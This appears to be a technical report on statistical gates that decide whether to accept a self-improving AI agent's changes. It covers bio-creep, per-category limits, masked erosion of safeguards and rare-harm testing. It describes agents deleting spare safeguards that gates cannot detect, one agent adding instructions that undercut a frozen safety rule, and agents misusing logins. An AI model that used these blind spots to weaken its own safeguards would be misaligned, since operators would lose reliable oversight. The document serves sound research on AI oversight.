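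In an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, an agent produced useful changes to itself, but the gate had too few validation tasks to confirm most of them. Three methods of changing the agent's code generated 288 candidates. On separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of each method's candidates appeared to meet the target, though these shares are very uncertain. The gate, which had 48 validation tasks for each decision, accepted two. It rejected one candidate with an estimated gain of 14.6 points from failed tasks because the lower bound on that gain was 3.8, below the target of 5. Further runs on the separate tasks supported a real overall gain of at least 5.6 points.

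### Changes that remove the guarantee of learning

The limits so far concern whether a gate can recognise an improvement. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* identifies a different danger: a series of apparent improvements can leave the agent unable to learn reliably from its data.

The result depends on *capacity*, which the paper measures by the largest number of examples that a family of prediction rules can label in every possible way. Suppose an agent answers yes or no according to the sign of a polynomial in one variable. A polynomial of degree d can match any set of answers on d + 1 different points. If the agent raises the degree whenever that improves its fit, it can eventually match 1,000 examples perfectly, even if the answers are random. Its fit is then no evidence that it will be right about the next example.

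The paper proves that an agent keeps a guarantee of learning, whatever the distribution of its data, if and only if all the prediction rules it could reach by modifying itself form a family of limited capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough, because the combined family can still have unlimited capacity.

The proposed gate caps capacity in advance and rejects any change that would leave the capped family. It also requires a measured gain larger than τ plus twice the largest likely measurement error for any rule in that family. With high probability, every accepted change reduces the true error rate by at least τ. Because the limit on measurement error covers the whole family at once, the gate can reuse the same validation tasks for any number of attempts.

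The cap is easiest to apply when the agent can change only a short text. An agent that may write any prompt of up to 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, can choose among about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts. By a standard bound for finite families, about 900,000 validation tasks would be enough to recognise a gain of 5 points. That is a lot for one test, but fewer than the 1.6 million pairs needed for a hundred fresh tests.

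The same kind of bound is usually too loose to be useful for changes to a large network's weights. The paper acknowledges that large networks often do much better on new data than worst-case theory predicts. An agent that exceeds the cap may therefore keep learning well, but it loses a guarantee that would have held for any distribution of tasks.

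## Preventing slow loss of safety behaviour

An average score can rise while safety falls, so a gate has to limit the loss on each measure separately. Even then, small losses can add up if the gate compares each candidate only with the version it would replace. Medical statisticians had already met this problem in drug trials.

### Bio-creep in medical software

Some drug trials only have to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each trial compares its drug with the last one that passed, a series of drugs can all pass even though each is slightly worse than the one before. Statisticians call this gradual decline *bio-creep*.

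*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether the same thing could happen to diagnostic software that its maker keeps retraining. The US Food and Drug Administration had until then approved only software that stayed fixed, but it had proposed letting companies agree in advance on a procedure, or gate, for releasing updates without further review. The researchers counted an update as acceptable if it improved either sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and worsened the other by no more than 5 points.

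They simulated several gates, 50 times each. The first two columns of figures show sensitivity at the end of the run, and the last shows its average during the run. Results for specificity were almost the same.

| What the gate compares each update with | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals get better and worse in turn | Every proposal is much better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it rejects every update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
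| Nothing, and it accepts every update | no better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Every approved version, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

In the first simulation, each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between the two. Any one of these changes was acceptable, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. The gate that compared each proposal only with the latest version accepted about nine of them, and the software lost about 7 points on both measures.

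Comparing each update with the first version prevented this, but it failed in the second simulation, where the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Once the software was well above its starting level, an update much worse than the current version could still beat the first one. The gate accepted 42 updates on average, and the software lost much of what it had gained.

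The gate that compared each update with every approved version did well in both cases, but it was slower. When every proposal was a large improvement, its average score during the run was 1.8 points lower than that of the gate that used the latest version, although both finished at about 80%. Its error budget allowed an average of up to 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 rounds and then renewed, so it didn't limit total errors over the software's life. A variant that earned extra budget after clear improvements gave similar results. Feng and colleagues concluded that an automatic gate could not limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement, and suggested that experts re-examine the software every couple of years.

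These results assume that the patient population stays the same, because the gates control their error rate only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. In a further simulation, which of two versions was better changed from one period to another. Software updated through the budgeted gate averaged 68.7% sensitivity, against 71.2% for software that was never updated. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) studies this problem.

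### A limit on every category

TAME, the gate that Hamm and Zhang propose for self-improving agents, sorts the test tasks into categories and accepts a candidate only if it meets two conditions:

candidate's average − incumbent's average ≥ required gain

candidate's score in each category ≥ reference score in that category − tolerance

A safety test can be one of the categories. The reference can be the incumbent, the starting version or the best version so far, which may differ between categories.

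The choice matters more than it seems to. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points, the required gain is 0.5 points, and the gate measures scores exactly. The agent starts with scores of 100% on a safety category and 0% on a new kind of task. Each candidate loses 5 points on safety and gains 6 on the new task, which raises the average of the two scores by 0.5 points.

| Changes accepted | Safety | New task | Average |
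|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 95% | 6% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 90% | 12% | 51.0% |
| 8 | 60% | 48% | 54.0% |
| 16 | 20% | 96% | 58.0% |

If the gate compares each change with the incumbent, it accepts all sixteen, because each one lowers the safety score by no more than the tolerance. Together they lower it by 80 points, while the average rises every time. If the gate compares each change with the starting version, it accepts the first and rejects the second, because 90% is more than 5 points below 100%. Comparing with the best score so far gives the same result, because that score is also 100%.

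Requiring a larger gain shortens the chain of changes but doesn't prevent the loss. If every change must raise the average by 5 points, each one has to gain 15 points on the new task, which leaves room for only six changes. Together, those six still lower the safety score by 30 points.

The agent in the running example takes unauthorised actions on 1% of tempting tasks. If a gate allows each change to increase that rate by half a percentage point over the incumbent, ten accepted changes could raise it to 6%. If the gate instead compares each change with the starting version, the limit stays at 1.5%, plus an allowance for measurement error. Seldonian limits have the same advantage because they are fixed in advance, whereas the losses TRUST allows can add up from one change to the next.

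### Why a fixed reference bounds the total loss

Suppose every measured score is within e of the true score, and the gate uses the starting version as its reference. For any category and any later version, three facts hold:

1. The starting version's measured score is at least its true score minus e.
2. The later version's measured score is at least the starting version's measured score minus the tolerance, or the gate would have rejected it.
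3. The later version's true score is at least its measured score minus e.

Combining them gives

later version's true score ≥ starting version's true score − tolerance − 2e

The result doesn't depend on the number of accepted changes, so a thousand changes together can lower a category's score no more than one can. The same is true when the reference is the best score so far, because that reference never falls. When the reference is the incumbent, each new version is compared only with the one before it, so the possible loss grows with each acceptance.

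The bound cannot be any tighter. With a tolerance of 2 points and measurement errors of up to 5 points, a starting version that truly scores 80% might measure 75%, and a candidate that truly scores 68% might measure 73%. The measured drop is 2 points, so the gate accepts the candidate if its average is high enough, even though the category's true score has fallen by 12 points, or 2 + 2 × 5.

The guarantee is very weak on small tests. Hamm and Zhang calculate that with six categories, 300 decisions and 100 tasks per category at each decision, e is 24 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the guarantee rules out only losses above 53 or 54 points. With 20,000 tasks per category, it rules out losses above about 8 points.

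Another example shows how the two fixed references differ. One category's score rises from 50% to 80% over six changes. After that, each of 25 proposals would lower that score by 1.9 points and raise the overall average by 0.8. The tolerance is 2 points.

| Reference version | Later proposals accepted | Final score in the category | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 25 | 32.5% | 65.0% |
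| Starting version | 16 | 49.6% | 57.8% |
| Best so far | 1 | 78.1% | 45.8% |

An unsafe starting version is a poor reference for a safety measure. Suppose an early repair cuts unauthorised actions from 5% to 1%. If the gate still compares new versions with the starting one, later changes could undo the whole repair and still pass. Comparing them with the best score so far would prevent this.

Using the best score so far as the reference can make the gate too strict. That score is the highest of several noisy measurements, so it tends to be too high (the optimizer's curse), and the gate may then reject good candidates for failing to match a lucky result. In their experiments, Hamm and Zhang reduce this effect by setting the reference one standard error below the measured score.

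### Losses that disappeared before the end

Hamm and Zhang tested these gates on artificial agents, using six task categories, 300 proposals per run and a tolerance of 5 points. They also varied how often a change that helped one category harmed another.

When the tests were large enough for the guarantees to apply, none of the 608,743 accepted changes lowered the true average. Even so, a category fell by as much as 50 points in one run when the gates compared changes with the incumbent. When they compared changes with the starting version, the largest loss in any run was 11 points. This protection made adoption slow. With 100 tasks per category, the gates accepted only one change in 18,000 runs.

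The researchers therefore also tried a less demanding setting, which used 100 tasks per category and required a gain of two standard errors. Its guarantees were too weak to be useful, but its measured results were much better. The table covers three artificial problems in which improvements in different categories conflicted strongly.

| Gate | Runs in which a category fell more than 20 points below its start | Average gain (points) |
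|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 40–98% | 19–44 |
| Required gain on the average only | 25–82% | 10–35 |
| Tolerance against the incumbent | 20–58% | 8–35 |
| Tolerance against the starting version | at most 1% | 2–31 |
| Tolerance against the best so far | under 1% | 2–23 |

When proposals were compared with the incumbent, losses became more common as runs got longer. In one problem, 15% of runs had lost a category after 100 proposals, 40% after 200 and 58% after 300. Setting the tolerance to zero prevented nearly all these losses but also blocked many useful changes. In a version of that problem with less conflict, the zero-tolerance gate gained 8 points, while a gate with a 5-point tolerance measured against the starting version gained 46 and gave similar protection.

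The test items also had to stay hidden from the proposer. When the proposer could see them and write fixes for particular items, a gate that relied only on the starting reference lost a category in 68% of runs, almost as often as keep-if-better.

In a second set of experiments, the small language model Qwen3-4B rewrote its own instructions for six kinds of puzzle. The researchers tested each gate in 15 runs of 50 proposals. They scored every adopted version on 500 separate questions for each kind of puzzle, so they could see losses during the run as well as at the end.

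| Gate | Average gain (points) | Runs with a category more than 20 points below its start, at any time | Same, at the end | Average largest fall below the best level (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 44 | 7 of 15 | 0 | 25 |
| Required gain on the average only | 40 | 6 of 15 | 0 | 19 |
| Tolerance against the incumbent | 34 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Tolerance against the starting version | 37 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
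| Tolerance against the best so far | 34 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Without a limit on each category, 13 of 30 runs lost a category at some point. In all 13, the average was above its starting level when the loss appeared. In 12 of them the lost category was simple geometry, whose score fell from 29% to between 0 and 8%. The damaged version stayed in use for 1 to 21 of the 50 decisions, but by the end the lost category was above its starting level in all 13 runs. Testing only the final version would have missed every loss, although users would have encountered them.

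These categories recovered partly because the model received examples of its failures in each one and could correct them. A proposer that never receives examples of the agent's safety failures may be less likely to repair them, so a safety loss might last longer.

The difference between 13 of 30 runs and none of the 30 with a fixed reference is too large to be due to chance, but 13 in 30 is not a typical rate, because Hamm and Zhang chose puzzles that conflicted strongly. In a sample of 100 proposed rewrites, 66 raised the average while lowering some category by more than 5 points. The runs were also too short to show losses adding up under the gate that compares each change with the incumbent, which accepted only about four changes per run. Compared with keep-if-better, using the starting reference reduced the gain by 6 points, and using the best-so-far reference reduced it by 10.

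### Safeguards that hide each other's loss

A limit on each category works only if the loss shows up in a score. So, Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, study a loss that doesn't. Their main example is an assistant that keeps notes of login details and must never use another person's account. Its instructions contain four safeguards:

- each note names the owner of the login
- the agent checks noted details against the requester's own before using them
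- after logging in, it checks whose account it has opened
- it may use only the requester's logins.

The researchers tested every combination of these safeguards on tasks whose notes contained someone else's login, and measured how often the agent misused it.

| Safeguards left | Tasks with misuse |
|---|---|
| All four | 0% |
| All except the owner's name | 0.8% |
| The check after logging in and the general rule | 5.8% |
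| The general rule only | 16.7% |
| None | 69.2% |

*Safeguard depth* is the smallest number of safeguards whose removal would push the harm rate above a chosen limit, here 5%. This assistant starts with a depth of 2, because removing both the owner's name and the check before login raises misuse to 5.8%. Removing only the owner's name reduces the depth to 1 but raises misuse by less than a percentage point. Because the remaining safeguards still prevent nearly all the harm, So and colleagues call such a deletion *masked*. They call the gradual loss of depth *masked erosion*.

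A gate that tests only the candidate cannot measure the candidate's depth, which depends on how it would behave if another safeguard failed. Hamm and Zhang acknowledge that TAME would not flag a masked deletion, whichever reference version it used.

### Which gates kept their safeguards

So and colleagues ran 411 loops under ten gates. In 393 of them, each round's proposal was to delete one of the remaining safeguards, chosen at random, and the gate accepted or rejected it. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the instructions freely. Some loops used the login assistant, and others used a simulated service in which the agent deletes old entries but must keep any still in use. A typical loop had eight rounds, and in each one the gate compared the current and proposed versions on 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap.

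The table shows six loops per gate for the login assistant, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model. The last column shows the results of running the final instructions on Qwen3-30B, a weaker model.

| Gate | Loops that became unsafe | Average final depth | Misuse on the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| The same, but reject any new harm seen in the 40 tasks | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
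| The same, but with 120 runs on trap tasks | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Keep-if-better, and test with each safeguard removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Paired significance test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The extra runs on trap tasks kept the assistant safe on its original model, but five of the six final versions had a depth of only 1. In a variant of the other environment, where only one safeguard blocked each kind of trap, the same gate rejected all 23 harmful deletions that reached it. Large safety tests are therefore much better at catching the loss of a sole safeguard than the loss of a spare one.

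Deleting a safeguard from the login assistant had little effect on how many tasks it solved, so the paired test accepted only 4% of the deletions. Keep-if-better accepted 48%, mostly by chance. But the paired test was also slow to accept real improvements, passing a rewrite worth 7.5 points only 8% of the time. Even with the paired test, the researchers project that the chance of the assistant being unsafe would rise from 19% after 64 rounds to 77% after 200.

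### Why a larger test can remove more safeguards

Safeguards often use time or steps that the agent needs for its task. In one version of the clean-up service, the agent could take only three steps. It solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting a safeguard therefore produced a real improvement in the score, which a significance test is designed to accept. With the paired test, the service became unsafe in 7 of 12 loops.

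A larger test makes this worse because it can detect smaller gains. Suppose a safeguard prevents the agent from finishing 15% of its tasks. On a 20-task test, removing the safeguard lets the agent finish about three more tasks. That is too few to pass a paired test at the 5% level, which requires at least five gains even if there are no losses. On a 40-task test, the agent finishes about six more, so the gate can accept the removal.

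The experiments by So and colleagues matched this calculation. They controlled the share of tasks blocked by the rule "ask the owner before deleting". When the rule blocked 15% of tasks, all six loops with 20-task tests stayed safe and all six with 40-task tests became unsafe. When it blocked about 3%, all six loops with 40-task tests stayed safe, but five of six with 120-task tests became unsafe. The 120-task result is less certain because those tests repeated tasks from a pool of 60. Counting each task only once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances.

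Testing task success more thoroughly does not protect safeguards that get in the way of the task. Removing such a safeguard really does improve task success, so a larger test only measures the improvement more accurately.

### When the model changes

Lost depth does harm when something else changes, such as the model. To separate this effect from danger that was already present, So and colleagues looked only at final versions of the login assistant that were still safe on DeepSeek. When moved to Qwen3-30B, the versions that had passed the paired test misused logins in 0.4% of runs, compared with 30% for those from keep-if-better and similar gates.

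The weaker model relied mainly on the owner's name in each note. It misused logins in 2 of 200 runs with versions that kept the name and at least one other safeguard, and in 89 of 200 runs with versions that lacked the name. DeepSeek didn't need the name because it reliably followed other safeguards, so its tests showed little sign that the name mattered.

The size of this effect depends on the new model. On two stronger models, the gap between the gates was only 2.5 points. Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary login tasks, so few operators would choose it for this job. The experiments show how lost depth can lead to harm, but they don't measure how often this would happen in practice.

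A safeguard can also weaken while its text stays the same. Three runs of the prompt optimiser GEPA on the login assistant all kept the rules on using logins word for word, but two rewrote the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still followed the rules. Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 of 40 runs with one rewritten version and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with 0 of 80 with the original. Three GEPA runs are too few to estimate how common this is.

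So and colleagues recorded 177 predictions before running the relevant experiments. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 partly held and 6 could not be scored. Only 7 of the 14 tests behind the main claims came out as predicted. Most of the others missed a numerical threshold while pointing in the expected direction, or found a stronger effect than predicted. One failure matters for gate design. The researchers expected that rejecting any change that caused new harm in the test would be enough when each trap had a single safeguard, but five of six loops became unsafe because a test with about four trap tasks often didn't include the relevant trap. The idea that chance explains the deletions in the login assistant also came later, after the researchers' prediction that the deletions would bring real gains had failed. The predictions about test size are stronger evidence, since the researchers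 fixed them before those loops ran and all of them held.

### Two ways to preserve depth

One remedy is to stop the agent from editing its safety instructions. In four of the free-rewriting loops, the system restored the original safety text before testing each candidate. The final versions solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks, up from 40% at the start and higher than under any other gate in those loops. They caused no harm on DeepSeek and misused logins in 1.9% of runs on Qwen3-30B. In the three-step clean-up service, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six loops safe, but task success was about 5 points lower than with keep-if-better.

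To freeze safety text, someone has to know which text matters. One of the agents added a tip elsewhere in its instructions that discouraged "extra profile/account checks", which worked against a frozen rule. Freezing also prevents the agent from improving its safety text.

The other remedy is to test depth directly. The gate measures harm on trap tasks with each of the candidate's safeguards removed in turn and the others in place. It accepts the candidate only if harm stays within the limit every time. A candidate that is safe both as it stands and with any one safeguard missing has a depth of at least 2. With four safeguards, this takes four extra tests. Guaranteeing a depth of 3 would also require testing with each of the six pairs removed.

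This gate kept every loop safe in both environments. For the login assistant, it used about as much testing as the gate with 120 trap runs, and its final versions had a harm rate of 4% on the weaker model, compared with 21%. Their average depth was still only 1.33, because each test had 30 runs, and a version with a true harm rate of 10% passes a test of that size 18% of the time. In the three-step clean-up service, the gate kept three safeguards that slowed the agent down, which reduced task success by 35 points compared with keep-if-better.

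The gate also checks only whether safeguards are present, not whether each one still works. In all three free-rewriting loops that used the gate, the agent weakened the check before login, and the gate accepted the change because the other safeguards compensated for it.

### The losses each rule bounds

| Rule | What it bounds | What can still be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Required gain on the average | any fall in the average | any single category |
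| Tolerance against the incumbent | the loss in a category from one change | much more over many changes |
| Tolerance against the starting version | the total loss below the starting level | improvements made since the start |
| Tolerance against the best so far | the total loss below the best level | spare safeguards |
| Frozen safety text | edits to that text | its effect, if other text works against it |
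| Test with each safeguard removed | harm after one listed safeguard fails | safety if two fail, or if the model changes |

The first four bounds allow for measurement error, and they depend on how closely the scores match what the operator cares about. If the scores in a category can differ from this by up to b, the possible loss grows by 2b. When a language model with an unknown bias does the scoring, there is no bound.

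None of these rules protects behaviour that nobody measures. If no category covers sending files to outsiders, an agent could start doing so without any change in its scores, and every gate in the table could accept the change that caused it. The operator can add a category once someone notices the problem, but a reference taken from the incumbent at that point would already include the damage. To measure the original level, the operator would need to have kept the starting version and score it on the new category.

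## How much testing a rare harm requires

The most serious harms are often rare, and a small test will usually miss them. Suppose an operator requires that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of an agent's tasks involve an unauthorised payment. An agent with five times that rate would still have about a 60% chance of completing a 1,000-task test without making one.

### The rule of three

If a harm occurs with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the gate needs a test that an agent with rate p would pass at most 5% of the time:

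(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, pn must be about 3, so

upper limit on the rate ≈ 3/n

If a harm never occurs in n trials, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without the harm. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the number of trials rises to about 46,000. The rule is close even for small tests. For no events in 20 trials, it gives a limit of 15%, while *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives an exact limit of 13.9%.

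With an error budget, the number of clean trials required rises slowly as more candidates are tested. Under the Statistical Gödel Machine's schedule, the first candidate would need about 37,000 clean trials, the tenth 77,000 and the hundredth 122,000.

The trials must be independent and resemble the agent's real work, so thirty attempts at one task do not count as thirty independent samples. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported rate of 0%, without the number of trials or the rounding rule, does not establish that the count was zero.

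*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that below a certain harm rate, a clean result from any test within budget is uninformative, however varied the prompts. Counting borderline cases as harm can help, because they are more common and so easier to measure. But the result then applies to the broader category, and a change in the number of borderline cases may not reflect a change in the number of serious ones.

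### When a harm appears

If one harm occurs in n trials, the upper limit on the harm rate rises from about 3/n to 4.74/n. One unauthorised payment in 30,000 tasks therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300. To bring the limit back to 1 in 10,000, the gate must require 47,400 trials with no more than one harm.

An operator can plan for this by allowing a few harms from the start:

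| Harms allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | True rate at which a candidate passes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 134,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 1 in 57,500 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 1 in 41,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 1 in 27,000 |

If a test allows no harms, a candidate must be about 13 times safer than the limit to pass reliably. One that is twice as safe as the limit would pass 22% of the time. Larger tests that allow some harms reject fewer acceptable candidates.

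The operator must choose the row before testing. Suppose the operator plans for 30,000 clean trials but would extend the test to 47,400 if one harm occurred. A candidate exactly at the limit would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets a second chance.

### Why "no worse than before" takes more trials

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a small language model before and after extra training on secure code. The model had to write code that compares two secret tokens without its running time revealing anything about them. Each version typically made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts, which was too few to tell whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that it had.

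If neither version causes any harm in testing, either could still be the safer one, so testing has to produce some harms before it can show which is safer. Showing at the 5% level that the candidate is safer takes at least five harms, all from the incumbent, by the same calculation that McNemar's test uses for wins and losses.

An incumbent that causes harm in 1 of every 10,000 trials, on average, needs about 50,000 trials to produce five harms. The candidate needs the same number, for a total of 100,000, even if it never causes harm. Showing that such a candidate's harm rate is below a fixed ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would take only 30,000 trials.

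More often, the candidate is about as safe as the incumbent. Suppose both have a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and the operator will tolerate 1.5 in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of passing a test against a fixed ceiling of 1.5 in 10,000, the candidate needs roughly 330,000 trials. To have the same chance of showing that its rate is no more than 0.5 in 10,000 above the incumbent's, it needs about a million trials, split between the two versions, because both rates are uncertain. If the operator already knows the incumbent's rate precisely from past use, they can use it to set a fixed ceiling and avoid most of the extra testing.

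### Systems that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Civil aircraft rules limit critical systems to one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this limit is not unreasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

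In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take, on average, 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

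Extrapolating from a history of repairs can also require impractically long testing. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Some systems can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure falls to 16 days. An agent that rarely makes payments could be tested on thousands of simulated payments in a day. But someone has to check each result, which often takes longer than running the test.

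Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude from a clean record. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failure, then

chance of running for a further time t without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 30,000 clean tasks, the chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean is 91%, but for the next 30,000 it is only 50%. This observer would have to see a billion clean hours before having even odds of another billion.

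A repair further weakens the evidence from earlier testing. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can reduce reliability, so confidence has to come from a long run without failures after the repair. Every change a self-modifying agent accepts raises the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini also cite evidence that large programs can reach a point where another fix is as likely to do harm as good.

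They advise designing systems so that the software does not have to be extremely reliable. Guidelines for British nuclear plants, for example, did not allow anyone to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The plants also relied on separate safety mechanisms.

An operator could do the same with payments. If the agent attempts an unauthorised payment on 1 in 10,000 tasks and a separate check misses 1 in 100 of those attempts, an unauthorised payment goes through on one task in a million. About 30,000 trials of the agent and 300 of the check, all without a failure, can support limits at these levels, whereas testing the combination directly would take 3 million. This works only if the check catches the agent's real mistakes as reliably as it catches the test cases, and if later changes don't weaken it without anyone noticing, as in masked erosion.

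### What the incumbent's record is worth

If an agent's current version has completed a million tasks safely and the new version differs only slightly, that record seems worth using, but someone has to decide how much of it applies to the new version.

A Bayesian assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as test results arrive. Few people can justify a complete prior. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

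Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied this method to replacements. In one of their cases, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 tasks and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Both beliefs hold together with a probability of at least 89%. In the remaining 11%, nothing rules out a new system that always fails. Before any tests, the worst-case probability of failure on the next task is therefore

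0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 = 11.1%

Ten clean tests reduce this to 0.5%, because a system that always fails could not have passed them. After 1,000 clean tests it is 0.104%, and after 10,000 it is 0.1%. It can never fall below 0.1%, because the assessor's beliefs are consistent with both the old and new systems failing on exactly 1 in 1,000 tasks.

The assessor can do better with more detailed knowledge of the old system. Suppose its record supports a full range of probabilities for its failure rate, with an average of 1 in 1,000. The method then gives these worst-case rates for the new system, in expected failures per 100,000 tasks:

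| Clean tests of the new system | Certain it is no worse | 99% sure | 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52 | 54 | 67 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 16 | 26 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 13.5 |

Slight overconfidence matters little after 1,000 tests but a great deal after 100,000. If the assessor claims certainty when only 99% confidence is justified, the last figure should be a third higher. If only 90% is justified, it should be almost five times higher. Further testing cannot remove this doubt, so at 90% confidence the worst-case rate never falls below about 10 per 100,000.

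Even if the new system is certain to be no worse than the old one, that does not justify treating the old system's record as the new system's own. An assessor who used the old system's probabilities as the prior for the new one would expect about 1 failure per 100,000 after 100,000 clean tests, when the cautious figure is 2.9 per 100,000. A system that is no worse could match an excellent predecessor but be little better than a mediocre one.

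A longer record for the current version can increase the testing its replacement needs. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to a new city, and the same mathematics applies to a new version. At first, failure-free miles in the old city reduce the number needed in the new one, but beyond some point the number needed rises again without limit. A longer record in the old city makes the assessor surer that the car was almost perfect there, and the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out a much worse failure rate in the new city in exactly that case.

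These methods require a defensible figure for how confident an operator can be that a change leaves the agent no worse. Littlewood and colleagues suggest using the history of similar changes. For self-modifying agents, that history may be discouraging, since most of the rewritten instructions in Hu and Tang's experiments did not improve task success, but an operator would need a separate history for safety.

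### Testing where harm is likely

An operator can learn more from each trial by choosing tasks where harm is more likely. Suppose 1% of real tasks tempt the agent to make an unauthorised payment and the other 99% never do. The overall rate will then be below 1 in 10,000 if the agent makes such payments on fewer than 1% of the tempting tasks. Showing that takes about 300 clean trials on tempting tasks, instead of 30,000 on the usual mix of tasks.

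Salako and colleagues give the conditions for this argument. Within each type of task, the test cases must resemble real ones, and the test must include more of the types on which the system fails more often. The harm rate in the test is then at least as high as in real use. The argument fails if the operator has misjudged which tasks are dangerous. In the example, a harm rate of 1 in 5,000 on the supposedly safe tasks would put the agent at almost twice the limit, and the 300 trials would not reveal it.

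Operators can also save trials by rerunning only the work that a change affects. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) replay an agent's logs to find where a proposed change would first make a difference. If it would make a difference in 2% of 30,000 logged tasks, the operator may need to rerun only 600. The method assumes that everything else stays the same, that the logs contain enough detail, and that the agent doesn't change its behaviour in anticipation.

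### Making failures common enough to measure

Importance weighting, which can evaluate a new policy from old records, can also measure rare harms, and is then usually called importance sampling. The tester samples from an altered model that fails more often, then weights each failure to reflect its probability under the real model. If the altered model fails in 100 of 500 samples and each failure has a weight of 0.0005, the estimated rate for the real model is 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimates of about this size from 500 samples per prompt.

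The altered model has to produce every important kind of failure. If two kinds are equally common in the real model but the altered one produces only the first, the estimate will usually be half the true rate, with no sign that anything is missing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that when the altered model produces some failures too rarely, their weights can become enormous and the estimate can collapse. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, repeatedly shifting effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

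Reichherzer and colleagues developed a method that suits a gate for newly trained models, because it uses the versions from before and after training. It works as follows:

1. Calculate how the safety training changed the probability of each possible next token.
2. Reverse that change, and keep going past the original model until failures become common.
3. Collect one batch of answers there and count the failures.
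4. Use the token probabilities of the failed answers to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as the change is restored.
5. Extrapolate back to the original and trained models.

In the secret-token task, 124 of 1,024 answers (12%) were failures at a point 4.5 steps beyond the original model, on the side opposite the trained model. One step is the size of the training change. If each step toward the trained model divided the failure rate by 5, the trained model, 5.5 steps away, would fail about 1.7 times in 100,000. If each step divided it by 5.5, the trained model would fail once in 100,000, so a small error in this factor makes a large difference to the estimate.

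In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. That is accurate enough to detect a tenfold increase in harm, but not to show that a candidate's rate of harm is within 50% of the incumbent's. The method requires a clearly defined failure and access to both models' token probabilities, and it assumes that the slope stays roughly constant.

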